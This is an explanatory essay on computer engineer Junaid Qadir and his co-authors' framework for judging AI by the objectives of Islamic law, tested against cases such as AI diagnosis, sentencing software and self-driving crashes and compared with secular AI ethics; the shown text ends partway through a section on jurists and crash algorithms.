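# Junaid Qadir on Islamic ethics as a framework for AI

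## Who Junaid Qadir is and the Islamic terms he uses

Junaid Qadir is a Pakistani computer engineer and a professor at Qatar University in Doha. Since 2020 he has argued, nearly always with co-authors, that Islamic ethics should help determine which artificial intelligence (AI) systems people build and how societies govern them. The argument relies on the maqasid, the purposes that jurists say Islamic law serves. Classically, these are the protection of religion, life, intellect, progeny and property. Qadir trained as an engineer, not as a jurist or philosopher, so his collaborators matter more than in most accounts of one person's thought.

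### An engineer's career

Qadir earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering at the University of Engineering and Technology in Lahore in 2000 and a doctorate at the University of New South Wales in Australia in 2008, according to Geo News' *Pakistani scholars among winners of Facebook award for research in AI ethics* (2020). He spent more than seven years at Pakistan's National University of Sciences and Technology, moved to the Information Technology University in Lahore in December 2015, and became chair of its electrical engineering department in January 2019. He had left Lahore by the time his main paper on Islamic ethics and AI came out in 2022. Two recent profiles, Hamad Medical Corporation's *Junaid Qadir* and IEEE Education Society's *Junaid Qadir*, list him as Professor of Computer Engineering at Qatar University and credit him with more than 250 peer-reviewed articles.

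Very few of those articles concern religion. Many of the publications listed in Information Technology University's *Dr. Junaid Qadir* are about wireless networking, and some are about technology for poor and rural users, such as cheap internet access for villages and weather forecasts for farmers who read little. Machine learning takes up more of the list from about 2018 onward, and much of that work is about how it fails. Qadir and his colleagues studied adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input so that a trained model gets it wrong, and tried them on systems that classify network traffic and radio signals.

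Qadir draws on this technical work in his writing on ethics. In 2022, he and his co-authors wrote that AI applications are often neither robust nor safe, citing a survey of machine learning in healthcare that he had helped write. They also questioned whether such methods deserve trust in critical systems, citing another survey he had worked on, about attacks on self-driving cars.

His interest in religion also predates the 2022 paper. At a conference in September 2018, he and two colleagues presented a deep-learning system that identifies who is reciting the Qur'an, and won a best paper award. At the same conference, he and M. Suleman presented a paper on designing a course about ethics, Islamic values and technology.

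Qadir is willing to use AI in religious settings, which suggests he does not think Islamic ethics counts against AI in general. Qatar University has announced that he is leading a project to build a chatbot for Muslims with scrupulosity, a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder marked by intrusive doubts, repeated ritual washing and compulsive prayer. Qatar's national research council is paying $300,000 over 24 months. Specialists in Traditional Islamically Integrated Psychotherapy, which combines therapy with Islamic teaching, will supervise the chatbot's fine-tuning (further training on selected material).

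### The Facebook award

The work on Islamic ethics got its funding and partnership through a competition. In December 2019 Facebook, together with a research centre at the University of Hong Kong and Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, invited research proposals on AI ethics from the Asia Pacific region. The aim, according to Meta Research's *Facebook announces award recipients of the Ethics in AI Research Initiative* (2020), was to support independent research that took "local traditional knowledge and regionally diverse perspectives into account". Eight of more than 50 proposals from 12 countries and cities won, according to the Centre for Civil Society and Governance's *Facebook and HKU Announce the Winners of the Ethics in AI Research* (2020). The other winning proposals included studies of AI in aged care and of opaque AI systems in emergency medicine.

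Qadir was the principal investigator on one of the eight. His co-investigator was Amana Raquib, a philosopher at the Institute of Business Administration in Karachi. They called the project a "culturally informed pro-social AI regulation and persuasion framework", meant for Pakistan and the Muslim world. Qadir told Geo News that they would use the Islamic legal tradition and the work on its objectives to study current problems with AI, and would also engage with other ethical frameworks. The word "persuasion" probably reflects an older interest of his, since he co-wrote a review of persuasive technology for human development in 2017.

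In Daily Pakistan's *Incorporating the Muslim narrative in AI Research*, the two said that the grant covered only six months and that they expected the work to need more time and a bigger team to mature. They said they were motivated by the Muslim voice being "conspicuously lacking" from debates about AI ethics. They also foresaw two difficulties. The framework had to be true to Islamic principles while engaging with modern writing on technology, and it had to do justice to the diversity of Islamic scholarship.

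As part of the same project, they helped to convene a conference on Islamic ethics and AI in Lahore in December 2021. Facebook's support raises the worry that the company influenced the work. According to a note in the 2022 paper, the money was an unrestricted gift and the sponsors "did not set or influence the agenda". This is the recipients' own account, but it is believable, because the Hong Kong centre had announced that researchers would control their own timetable and publications, and the paper openly criticises Facebook. It quotes the company's old motto, "Move Fast and Break Things", as the spirit of a careless industry, and describes its personalised news feeds as a serious threat to elections. If Facebook shaped the work at all, it did so earlier, by asking for regional and traditional perspectives and so favouring proposals that offered one.

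### Who wrote what

Three joint papers carry most of the argument, and Qadir is first author of none of them.

Raquib is first author of the 2022 paper and Qadir is last, with B. Channa and T. Zubair between them. In engineering, the last author is often the senior researcher who leads the project, so Qadir's position does not imply a minor role. The four authors say that Raquib and Qadir conceived the paper together, and that Raquib, Channa and Zubair wrote the first draft. Qadir then edited it substantially, added sections and figures, reorganised it and rewrote the conclusion.

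The framework in the 2022 paper is Raquib's and predates the collaboration. She set it out in her 2015 book, *Islamic Ethics of Technology: An Objectives' (Maqasid) Approach*. The paper takes its detailed list of what each objective of Islamic law requires for technology from that book, and the authors warn that the list is her proposal and that scholars have not agreed on it.

Raquib, who holds a doctorate in religion, philosophy and ethics from the University of Queensland, described how she came to the approach in a May 2022 podcast, which the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab summarises in *Tech on Earth Features Dr. Amana Raquib on ‘Islam and Postmodern Technology’*. She said that Western academics had already produced plenty of criticism of technology, and that she wanted to construct something from an Islamic starting point. In her view, where people share no final values, efficiency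 becomes the highest value by default, and people accept "it saves time" as a justification. She also doubted that she could usefully advise a team on a single product, because each technology is connected to many others. These ideas all reappear in the 2022 paper, so Qadir should not get sole credit for them. He acknowledged that he needed her, telling Daily Pakistan that the project spanned engineering, philosophy and religion, and that she brought the humanities to it.

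One argument in the 2022 paper does look like Qadir's own. In an answer under his name in the Daily Pakistan interview, he said that a moral and legal code rooted in local culture, tradition and values "has a greater chance of being accepted" than one that people see as alien. The same point appears in nearly the same words in the paper's conclusion, which he rewrote. It is a practical argument about what will work in Muslim societies, so someone could accept it without believing that Islamic ethics is true.

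The other main collaborator is Ezieddin Elmahjub, an associate professor of law at Qatar University. According to the Islamic Law Blog, he studies where law, ethics and technology meet, including how Islamic jurisprudence applies to new legal problems. He has also written a book on intellectual property in Islamic thought. Raquib, Qadir and their colleagues thanked him in 2022 for help with the ideas in their paper. He was then first author, and Qadir second, of two works that go further into the legal sources. In *How to program autonomous vehicle (AV) crash algorithms* (2023), Elmahjub and Qadir drew on classical jurists to ask what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid a crash. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) tests how well language models know Islamic law and reason about it. Elmahjub is more likely than Qadir to have handled the medieval legal arguments in both works, though neither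 necessarily worked alone on any part.

Much less of the material is in Qadir's own words, and it comes from short interviews and press statements. In the Daily Pakistan interview, only four of the ten answers are attributed to him, three of them with added remarks from Raquib, and the other six name no speaker. In his most substantial answer, about what the project should achieve, he said that AI should bring people benefit (maslaha) and that its harms (mafsada) should be correspondingly reduced. For him, this involves making AI secure, transparent, accountable and inclusive. It should also put human wellbeing first, treat people with fairness and dignity, and let them thrive "physically, mentally, and spiritually". Most of this list could come from the ethics code of any large technology company, but not the word "spiritually", which has to be explained using the Islamic vocabulary.

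### The terms

**Sharia** is the moral and legal path that Muslims derive from the Qur'an and the Sunnah. The Sunnah is the practice of the Prophet Muhammad, which Muslims know through hadith, reports of what he said, did and approved. Raquib, Qadir and their colleagues use "sharia" to mean guidance on every part of individual and social life, inward as well as outward. This is far broader than the penal code that English speakers often take the word to mean.

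Scripture does not mention most modern questions, so jurists also use other sources. *IslamicLegalBench* lists ijma (the consensus of scholars on a question) and qiyas (reasoning by analogy) alongside the Qur'an and the Sunnah. In the textbook example of qiyas, jurists identify intoxication as the reason the Qur'an forbids wine and extend the ban to other intoxicants. Shiite jurists also use aql, or intellect, according to *Justification for requiring disclosure of diagnoses and prognoses to dying patients*, an article on medical ethics in Saudi Arabia.

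The same article acknowledges a difficulty for any "Islamic view" of AI: Muslims have no supreme legal authority, and scholars read the sources differently and have reached contradictory answers on some questions of medical ethics. Raquib, Qadir and their colleagues reply that because Muslims accept the sources as divine, they can always return to them to build a consensus, especially on questions without precedent. The medical disagreements give reason to doubt this, since those scholars shared the same sources.

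**Amanah**, or trusteeship, is something that a person holds in trust and must answer for, to God and to other people. If a neighbour leaves money with you, for example, you may not spend it, and you must return it when the neighbour asks. The Qur'an also uses the word for a trust that God offered to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, which they declined and human beings took up. The term applies easily to technology, because an engineer or a company often holds things that belong to others, such as medical records. Unlike the ordinary idea of responsibility, amanah makes the holder answerable to God as well, so a company that had satisfied its customers and its regulator would still owe God an account.

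**Adl** is justice, in the sense of giving each their due. Its opposite is **zulm**, injustice or oppression, which classical Arabic writers explained as putting a thing where it does not belong. Zulm is therefore broader than discrimination, and includes underpaying a worker or punishing the wrong person. The 2022 paper uses the word in a list of points on which speakers at the Lahore conference agreed, one of them being that nobody should use AI to promote or aid zulm in any form. Elsewhere the paper uses the English words "oppression" and "exploitation", with examples ranging from biased face recognition to poor pay for the workers who label training images.

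**Khilafa**, or stewardship, is the idea that human beings look after the earth on God's behalf. It comes from a verse in which God tells the angels that he is placing a khalifa, a deputy or successor, on the earth. The English word "caliph" has the same origin, but in ethics the term does not refer to a caliph's rule. Environmental writers use the term most. In a conversation presented by the Institute of Ismaili Studies, Professor Ozalp draws on khilafa and amanah to argue that people are accountable stewards of the earth, not its unrestricted owners. Applied to AI, the idea would bear on data centres' electricity use. Raquib, Qadir and their colleagues complain about the energy use and carbon emissions of training large models, though without using the word khilafa.

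**Falah** is success or flourishing in the Qur'anic sense, spiritual as well as worldly. Every call to prayer summons Muslims to prayer and then to falah. A person can be rich, healthy and long-lived and still fail to reach it. Like amanah and khilafa, the word is absent from the running text of the 2022 paper, but the idea is close to what Qadir told Daily Pakistan about thriving spiritually. The paper does use a related term, tazkiyah, the purification of the self, which it places under the objective of protecting religion. According to a short Qur'anic verse, whoever purifies the soul has attained falah. This is why the authors can object even to a machine that works perfectly. They hold that people develop morally through difficulty, including loss, pain and time alone, and that handing such tasks to a machine can deprive them of some of that development.

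## Testing an AI system against the objectives of Islamic law

Raquib, Qadir and their colleagues do not present their 2022 framework as a checklist, and they admit that developers still need usable tools for applying it. The paper's rules can still be put in a workable order, which helps because different rules decide different cases.

### The procedure

A reviewer first asks why anyone should build the system at all. Qadir and his co-authors complain that people who evaluate AI usually ask only how well it works, and assume that everyone should want more convenience and control. If the purpose seems worthwhile, the reviewer looks for a direct ruling in the Qur'an or the Sunnah. There will seldom be one on AI, so the reviewer has to weigh maslaha (human good) against mafsada (harm), taking account of local custom and of society as well as the individual.

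The five objectives (religion, life, intellect, progeny and property) determine what counts as good or harm. The authors take this list from sources including al-Ghazali, a theologian who died in 1111. They say that Islamic law strongly prohibits whatever could harm any of the five.

Next the reviewer ranks the goods at stake: essentials first, then needs, then enhancements. Zain (2024), in *Conceptualizing Maqāṣid Through an Ethical Framework*, traces these ranks to the jurist al-Shatibi, who died in 1388. Al-Shatibi held that failing to protect an essential can bring great loss in this life and the next, whereas needs make life easier and enhancements make it more beautiful. The 2022 paper adds that a good can change rank with circumstances. For instance, a translation app is a convenience for a tourist but might be close to essential for a refugee trying to describe chest pain to a doctor.

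Two rules of priority then apply. The good of the community comes before the good of an individual, and preventing harm comes before gaining benefit. Preventing harm to the community therefore ranks above both protecting one person from harm and gaining something for everybody. The authors illustrate this with industrial robots, which made production cheaper and more efficient for manufacturers. They ask whether society as a whole also benefited or instead suffered mass unemployment.

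The reviewer must also consider effects beyond the system's immediate ones. Under the principle of blocking the means, an act that is harmless in itself becomes unlawful because of what it leads to. This resembles ordinary reasoning from consequences, but the authors insist that the reviewer judge the consequences by the five objectives rather than by anyone's personal idea of harm and benefit.

Finally, the authors rely on virtue to lead people to act on the verdict. Designers, engineers, policymakers and users need the character to follow the objectives when nobody is checking. The authors think the objectives and virtues need each other, because virtues alone are too individual to guide public policy, and people without virtues will not properly understand the policies. They also expect a virtuous community to need less AI, since many applications meant to replace human services would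 be redundant where people look after one another.

This procedure has no separate step for justice, trusteeship (amanah) or stewardship (khilafa). Justice comes closest, because the authors often condemn injustice, using the English word, and note that some scholars, including Muhammad al-Ghazali (a twentieth-century Egyptian, not the medieval theologian), have added justice and freedom to the essentials. They do not use amanah or khilafa to test any system.

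Later writers have supplied those words. *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* (AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues, 2026) treats adl as the source of firm legal limits on AI and describes engineers' work as khilafa. Amaliah's *Muslims and the Machine* (2026), an essay by a Muslim sceptic of AI, applies amanah to personal data. Someone who pastes a friend's messages into a chatbot for advice on a reply may be giving a company something the friend shared in trust. The essay also discusses the 2022 paper, but it takes this idea of trust from other scholars.

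### Diagnosing disease

The paper's most developed example is AI that diagnoses illness. It describes the AI's advantage as speed, which it classes as an enhancement because speed only improves the process of saving lives. But a wrong diagnosis puts a life at risk, and life is an essential. Hospitals should therefore avoid using AI merely to increase efficiency if it endangers lives more than a human doctor would.

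Under that last condition, the machine may make mistakes, but it must be no more dangerous than the doctor it replaces. Researchers can measure whether it meets this standard.

In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presented a study, published in *Science*, of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. The system works through a simulated case step by step, asking questions and ordering tests. Several AI "doctors" each propose a diagnosis, then debate and check it before the system gives its answer. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases. Physicians who could use textbooks and search the internet got 36% right, and those without that help got 22%. On cases drawn from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

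The paper's own rule could now favour the machine, which missed 17 of every 100 diagnoses on the hard cases, while the better-equipped physicians missed 64. Greater accuracy also changes the ranking, because a correct diagnosis helps keep the patient alive and so serves an essential in a way that greater speed alone may not. If the results carry over to real patients, a hospital that kept relying on less accurate doctors would be the one putting life at risk.

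There are two reasons not to draw that conclusion for every hospital yet. The study did not establish what happens to patients, as noted in EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), and a correct diagnosis can still come too late or lead to bad treatment. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study of real patients, which should help. 박 also reports TechCrunch's objection that the physicians in the comparison were internists and generalists, whereas real hospitals send such cases to specialists or teams.

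The second objection shows that the rule does not specify which human doctor to compare the machine with. In a Boston teaching hospital, the right comparison is probably a team of specialists, but in a village in Sindh it may be a general practitioner, or nobody. The same machine could therefore fail the test in Boston and pass it in Sindh, which fits the authors' view that ranks depend on circumstances.

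The authors follow Jasser Auda, a contemporary scholar of the maqasid, in warning against judging one objective at a time, but their diagnosis example considers only life. A full assessment would go beyond accuracy to include effects on property and intellect. MAI-DxO reportedly cut the estimated cost of reaching a diagnosis to between a third and a half of that of existing systems, which is relevant to property. The effect on intellect would depend partly on whether doctors lost skill by relying on the system.

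Elsewhere in the paper, the authors imagine parents who decline an AI test for heart defects in their unborn child, and whose baby then dies. They ask whether the parents killed the child by refusing the technology. They offer this as an example of the new moral burdens AI creates, and leave the question open. But if the test saves lives, their framework gives the parents a strong reason to accept it.

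Trusteeship adds a reason, missing from the 2022 paper, why even a far more accurate machine might not be entitled to decide. *AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law* (2026) considers systems that predict what an unconscious patient would have wanted. Their supporters argue that relatives guess a patient's wishes little better than chance and that software can do better. The article replies that, in Islamic ethics, authority at the end of life comes from the duties of a guardian, a physician and, in complex cases, a jurist, not from predicting preferences. The physician's amanah does not depend on what the family or the patient prefers, and every morally significant act must have a human agent who answers for it before God. By the same reasoning, a hospital could let MAI-DxO advise a doctor, and even expect the doctor to follow it most of the time, but a person would still have to make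 the decision and answer for it.

### Sentencing and policing

The authors are stricter about criminal justice. Some American courts use software to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and judges may consult the score when sentencing. The authors say the principle of blocking the means would prohibit such a system, because a wrong sentence could compromise a person's life.

If the mere possibility of a wrong sentence were enough to rule out a method, it would also rule out human judges, who hand down wrong sentences without software. The authors do not ask whether the scores make such errors more or less common, although they did ask the equivalent question about doctors.

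An example from earlier in the paper would better support counting justice among the essentials, as Muhammad al-Ghazali did. Researchers found that COMPAS, a scoring system used in several US states, was biased against Black defendants. It labelled many of them high-risk while giving lower ratings to lighter-skinned people with similar or worse profiles. A court could use such a tool to reduce its total number of wrong sentences and still treat one group unjustly. The five classical objectives do not capture this injustice very well, since they concern what happens to people's lives and property more than how fairly a court distributes its mistakes.

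The framework is harder to apply to predictive policing, which uses past data to forecast crime, because life is at stake on both sides. Its promoters say it protects people from violence. The authors reply that a reviewer must also check whether it leads to more people of colour being arrested, jailed or physically harmed. They do not say predictive policing fails the test. The three ranks cannot settle the matter because both the protection and the harm concern an essential.

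The remaining rule, that the community comes before the individual, could easily support the police. A government could argue that everyone's safety outweighs the wrongful arrest of a few, and it could defend sentencing scores in the same way. The authors plainly do not want this result, since they ban the scores to protect individual defendants. They could answer that unjust arrests damage the whole community, especially when they fall on one part of it. This is plausible, but the outcome then depends on how a reviewer describes the harm. AbuTaleb and colleagues discuss a similar case, facial recognition, which can help find missing children and which China has used to persecute the Uyghurs. They leave scholars to determine which policy does less harm overall, without giving a formula for doing so.

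### How much risk is too much

In the 2022 paper's strictest sentence, the authors say that Islamic law prohibits an individual's gain if it has even a probability of harming others. Read literally, this rule would forbid almost any technology. A person who drives to work, for example, gains something and might hit a pedestrian. The rule would also contradict what the authors say about diagnosis, where they accept some risk to patients as long as it does not exceed the risk from a human doctor.

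Classical jurists were more lenient. Al-Qarafi (d. 1285) noted that scholars agreed nobody should ban the planting of vines for fear that someone might make wine. The 2022 paper is also more lenient in its later part, which reports on the 2021 Lahore conference. That report still puts preventing harm ahead of gaining benefit, but it gives priority to harms and benefits that are certain or highly probable over those that people merely suppose. This version is easier to defend, and it is the only one that fits the diagnosis example. It requires a reviewer to have evidence of how likely each harm is, so new evidence can change the verdict.

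The authors do make a serious argument for caution. They say the effects of AI are often hard to foresee and impossible to reverse, citing fake videos and news feeds that affect elections. A hospital can withdraw a diagnostic tool that performs badly, but nobody can rerun an election. This justifies demanding stronger evidence of safety where the damage would be permanent, but not treating every possible harm alike.

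AbuTaleb and colleagues start by weighing benefits against harms, drawing on a branch of jurisprudence devoted to balancing (fiqh al-muwazanat). Their model is the Qur'anic verse on wine and gambling, which acknowledges some benefit in both but declares the sin greater. They allow no weighing where Islamic law clearly forbids something. Elsewhere they also put preventing harm first, and they apply the rule quite strictly. If an AI system could improve children's education but risked exposing them to harmful content, they would prioritize preventing the exposure, though they do not say how large the risk must be.

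Evidence alone will not settle every case, because Muslim jurists disagree about what maslaha is. Elmahjub, who wrote with Qadir about self-driving cars, uses maslaha as the guide to AI in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics* (2023). He finds support in Islamic jurisprudence both for building AI to maximise overall utility and for rejecting utility as the only measure of value. Two reviewers could therefore agree on the facts about sentencing scores, both reason within the tradition, and still reach different conclusions.

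### How much the authors can claim to agree on

Raquib, Qadir and their colleagues say in their introduction that Islamic guidance on AI offers "a strong consensus on the definition of well-being" and on the good life. They contrast this with liberal societies, where each person decides what is good. Later they concede that the scriptural sources "are not univocal" and that the contents of each objective are Raquib's own proposal. They also report that scholars have disagreed about the number of objectives, and that some add honour to the five.

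These statements are compatible if the consensus is very general. Hardly any Muslim jurist would deny that Islamic law protects life and intellect. This agreement rules out a few things, such as an AI system built to spread addiction, but the detailed list is needed to settle what protecting intellect requires of a chatbot that writes students' essays.

The number of objectives also affects the verdicts. If honour is on the list, it would count heavily against a fake sexual video, which may not harm the victim's life or property. Justice, if included, would count against the recruitment tool Amazon tried out, which the 2022 paper describes as preferring men to women with similar credentials. A company reviewing either system needs to know whose list it is using. The authors could fairly answer that secular ethicists disagree about such things too, but they would then have to give up the claim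 that their own tradition offers a strong consensus.

### Objections from other Muslim writers

Some Muslim writers accept the objectives but find them too broad to regulate algorithms directly. AbuTaleb and colleagues, who take this view, want scholars and technologists to start from universal aims and derive narrower objectives for the digital world, and then the purposes behind particular design rules. From the protection of intellect, for example, they derive the objective that AI should support human moral reasoning and not replace it, and from that, requirements that a system disclose its limitations and refer personal religious questions to a qualified scholar. This approach would strengthen the 2022 framework, which goes almost straight from the five objectives to a verdict.

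AbuTaleb and colleagues also think that rules will fail unless the people who build AI have adab, meaning ethical character and good conduct. Raquib, Qadir and their colleagues agree in their 2022 paper, where they treat virtue as a quality of designers, policymakers and users. *Preventing AI Deepfake Abuse* (2025) describes a different proposal, in which developers integrate honesty, responsibility and fairness into the algorithms themselves to shape the system's own moral character. The 2022 paper contains nothing like this, and Raquib, Qadir and their colleagues would probably worry that it lets people delegate virtue to a machine.

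A deeper objection is that the objectives belong to law, and law alone is not enough for ethics. The Amaliah essay credits Ali, Bouzoubaa, Gelli, Hamzi and Khan (2025) with going further than the 2022 paper by making this argument. They draw on Taha Abderrahmane, a Moroccan philosopher who bases ethics on the trust that human beings accepted from God. From it they derive responsibilities towards God, knowledge and creation.

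According to Zain, Abderrahmane thinks that earlier scholars of maqasid theory, above all al-Shatibi, gave ethics too little attention. Al-Shatibi's ranking helps explain this criticism, since it places noble character in the lowest rank, among the enhancements. Someone who applied the ranking mechanically could conclude that honesty in an engineer is desirable but not essential.

This criticism applies only partly to the 2022 paper, because it places the virtues under tazkiyah, and so under religion, one of the essentials. The paper also cites Abderrahmane directly, both for the idea that moral theory and practice must inform each other and for his view that modern technology users think they are in control while surrendering to the market. It does not adopt his reconstruction of the maqasid or the concept of amanah at the centre of that reconstruction, and it remains closer to al-Shatibi,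 with a theory of character added.

Whether that is a weakness depends on whether Abderrahmane's alternative can guide a decision. Reset DOC's *The Question of Ethics*, a sympathetic introduction to his thought, notes that other paradigms also have a claim to the tradition. Zain is more critical and finds his version of the maqasid hard to put into practice and, as a legal theory, utopian. A hospital committee could already use the three ranks to review MAI-DxO, but might get less help from a responsibility towards creation. The Amaliah essay does use this responsibility to raise one practical question that the committee would probably not ask otherwise: how much drinking water the data centre uses.

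## Where he parts from secular AI ethics

Islamic and secular critics of AI share some concerns, such as how much water data centres use, but Raquib, Qadir and their colleagues claim that the two approaches differ at a deeper level. Their 2022 paper criticises the ethics guidelines that companies and governments publish, judging technology by its consequences, the attempt to align AI with human preferences, and the virtue ethics of the philosopher Shannon Vallor. Several of these objections are good, but many come from secular writers, and some apply equally to the paper's own framework.

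### Principles without a method

Qadir and his coauthors cite a survey by Anna Jobin and two colleagues of 84 AI ethics documents. More than half endorsed transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but their writers understood these words differently and gave them different weight. For example, two banks could both promise fair lending, but one might mean that every applicant faces the same credit threshold, and the other that men and women get loans at the same rate.

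The documents also change little in practice. Most have no legal force, and few tell a developer how to test a product. The authors add that some companies see ethics work as overhead because it brings no quick commercial return.

These complaints are fair, but they apply to the 2022 framework too. It has no working tool either, and its objectives are at least as open to interpretation as "fairness".

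Jessica Morley and colleagues sorted existing ethics tools by principle and project stage, so that a developer could look up, for instance, what might help with privacy during testing. Raquib, Qadir and their colleagues propose keeping the five common principles and adding the three ranks of essentials, needs and enhancements at each stage. They also note that the secular principle of avoiding harm resembles the Islamic principle of blocking the means.

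The ranks would help when principles conflict. A hospital choosing between a system that explains its diagnoses and one that makes fewer mistakes could put accuracy first, because accuracy protects life more directly. Ranking principles this way would be a useful amendment to secular ethics, but a much smaller break with it than the phrase "ethical bankruptcy", used in the paper for current approaches to AI, suggests.

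### Asking why

The authors demand that people ask why anyone should build a system, drawing on the media critic Neil Postman, who wrote that technology becomes "mythic" when people accept it without question. One of their examples is Deep Video Portraits, a project shown at a computer graphics conference in 2018, which produces realistic altered videos of people's faces. Its developers wanted to present the technology in an "approachable and fun way". The authors object that the developers did so without considering the harm it could do.

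Qadir and his co-authors reject the belief that technology is a neutral tool, good or bad depending on who uses it. People who believe this have little reason to examine why someone designed the tool. Qadir and his co-authors argue that a technology also changes its users and the society around it. They would ask what kind of society had come to need a machine to care for people before judging how well the machine does it.

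The question is worth asking, but the authors rely on secular critics such as Postman and Martin Heidegger to make their case, so they can hardly accuse secular thought as a whole of missing it. Their report on the 2021 Lahore conference also comes close to the view that technology is neutral. The participants agreed that AI is "an amplifying force" that people can use for good or evil, and many engineers would say the same.

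Some secular law now also regulates AI by its purpose. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits certain uses of AI however well the system works, including predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime.

### Consequences and preferences

Consequentialists judge an act by its results, and the best-known of them, utilitarians, look for the greatest total benefit. Qadir and his co-authors object that nobody can measure all of a technology's future effects, that nobody has settled how to define benefit, and that whoever does the calculation will bring their own bias to it. A social media company, for example, could count the hours people spend on its app as a benefit, even though many of them wish they had spent less time there.

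Yet the authors also weigh benefits and harms, as they did with AI diagnosis. Measuring both by the five objectives leaves less room for bias, but someone must still decide what each objective requires, and Raquib does so in the 2022 paper.

They go too far when they conclude that consequentialism and deontology, the ethics of duty, both "lack intention of virtue and goodness". That hardly describes Immanuel Kant, the most influential philosopher of duty, who held that nothing is good without qualification except a good will.

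Their objection to preference alignment is better. Researchers in value alignment try to make AI systems act on human values. The authors reply that the values these researchers find may only be the preferences of a person or community, which are not always right or just. For example, a letting agency's AI could correctly learn that some landlords prefer tenants of their own ethnic group.

Alignment researchers recognise this distinction. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, separates aligning AI systems with human preferences in general from machine ethics, which tries to give them appropriate moral values.

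AI companies have also moved towards moral judgment since 2022. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave, and revised it in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models must understand human intentions and values to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". The new version is organised around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, and OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed guidance on style. A model that met this description would act more like a conscientious professional than someone who only follows rules, which is close to what virtue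 ethicists ask of people.

The 2022 objection still applies to the foundation of the Spec, though. OpenAI puts faithfulness to human intent first and describes it as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". Within the boundaries the company sets, a user's aims count largely because the user has them. If someone wants an AI companion to save him the effort of making friends, he is pursuing what matters to him, but Raquib, Qadir and their colleagues would ask whether it is good for him.

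OpenAI also has trouble turning values into practice. The company says its current models do not yet fully follow the new Model Spec, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so do not teach a model how to handle difficult cases. Raquib, Qadir and their colleagues had said much the same about ethics guidelines.

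### Vallor's virtues

Qadir and his co-authors are most sympathetic to Vallor's book *Technology and the Virtues*. Vallor draws on Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist ethics to name twelve "technomoral" virtues, including honesty, self-control and humility, that people need to live well with technologies whose effects they cannot predict. Honesty, for example, involves both respect for the truth and the practical skill to express it in a technological setting. A person with this virtue would presumably check whether a shocking video was real before sharing it.

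The authors think Vallor is moving in the right direction but lacks a full account of human nature. They also say she overlooks how modern capitalism gets in the way of virtue. For example, a teenager will find it hard to practise self-control on an app whose designers are paid to keep her scrolling. But a secular critic could say the same and ask the government to regulate the app.

The point about human nature is harder to assess. Qadir and his co-authors acknowledge that leaving the subject out keeps Vallor's system flexible and universal. If she said that human beings exist to serve God, she would give believers a stronger reason to cultivate the virtues but lose many other readers. The authors adopt her virtues anyway, as part of tazkiyah.

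Qadir and his 2022 co-authors claim to offer a virtue ethics, but Elmahjub (2021), in *Islamic Jurisprudence as an Ethical Discourse*, had already observed that virtue ethics is not prominent in mainstream Islamic jurisprudence. The jurists he studied asked what a person should do more than what sort of person to be. Qadir and his co-authors partly concede this, writing that someone still needs to develop Islamic virtue ethics formally within maqasid theory. They can find material for it outside legal theory, for example in al-Ghazali's devotional writing, which they cite.

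### The unavoidable crash

Suppose a self-driving car's brakes fail as it approaches five pedestrians. It can carry on and probably kill them, or swerve onto the pavement and kill one person standing there. This is a version of the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967.

Speaking to WIRED UK, Qadir rejected the question and asked why anyone would build a device with only harmful options. The computer scientist Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad replied that nobody can avoid trade-offs. He cited al-Ghazali's discussion of a sinking ship and pointed out that human drivers already kill people.

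Ahmad has the stronger argument in this exchange. The engineer Noah Goodall concluded in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014) that automated cars will almost certainly crash sometimes, even when every sensor and algorithm works perfectly. A child can run into the road too close for any car to stop in time. A train can only brake or accelerate, but a car can also steer, so its software can compare several paths and choose the least harmful. He also concluded that some of these choices have a moral component, and that there is no obvious way to put complex human morals into software.

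Qadir's question would suit a device that could only do harm, but a self-driving car has harmless options on almost every journey. He would have a stronger case if he meant that the trolley problem is a poor guide to driving. According to *Algorithmic decision-making in AVs* (2019), a survey of the ethical and technical problems, the assumptions behind such thought experiments do not hold on real roads. Goodall also came to prefer a different approach, as the title of *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) indicates. A car distributes small risks all the time, for instance when it moves away from a lorry and closer to a cyclist. But a programmer who manages these risks still has to make many small trade-offs instead of one dramatic one, so this approach does not support refusing to make trade-offs.

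In 2022, Raquib, Qadir and their colleagues made a different case against self-driving cars. They said that nobody knows for certain whether such cars will cause fewer accidents, and that driving teaches people responsibility and empathy. They argued that an automated car might stop someone from causing a death on the road, but it wouldn't stop the same person, still untrained in self-restraint, from causing deaths elsewhere through rage.

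The safety evidence has improved since then. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has published figures showing far fewer injury-causing crashes per mile than human drivers have. A car with that record would pass the paper's test for medical AI. Driving may well teach patience, but pedestrians share the danger while drivers learn it. People can learn patience in other ways, and few people would object to buses on the ground that passengers miss this moral training.

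### What the jurists would tell a programmer

Qadir did help to answer the crash question in his 2023 paper with Elmahjub. Using maslaha as their method, they found two positions on preserving human life among classical jurists, one similar to deontology and the other to consequentialism. Elmahjub had already described this division in his own articles, and the jurists he discussed there are probably the joint paper's main sources.

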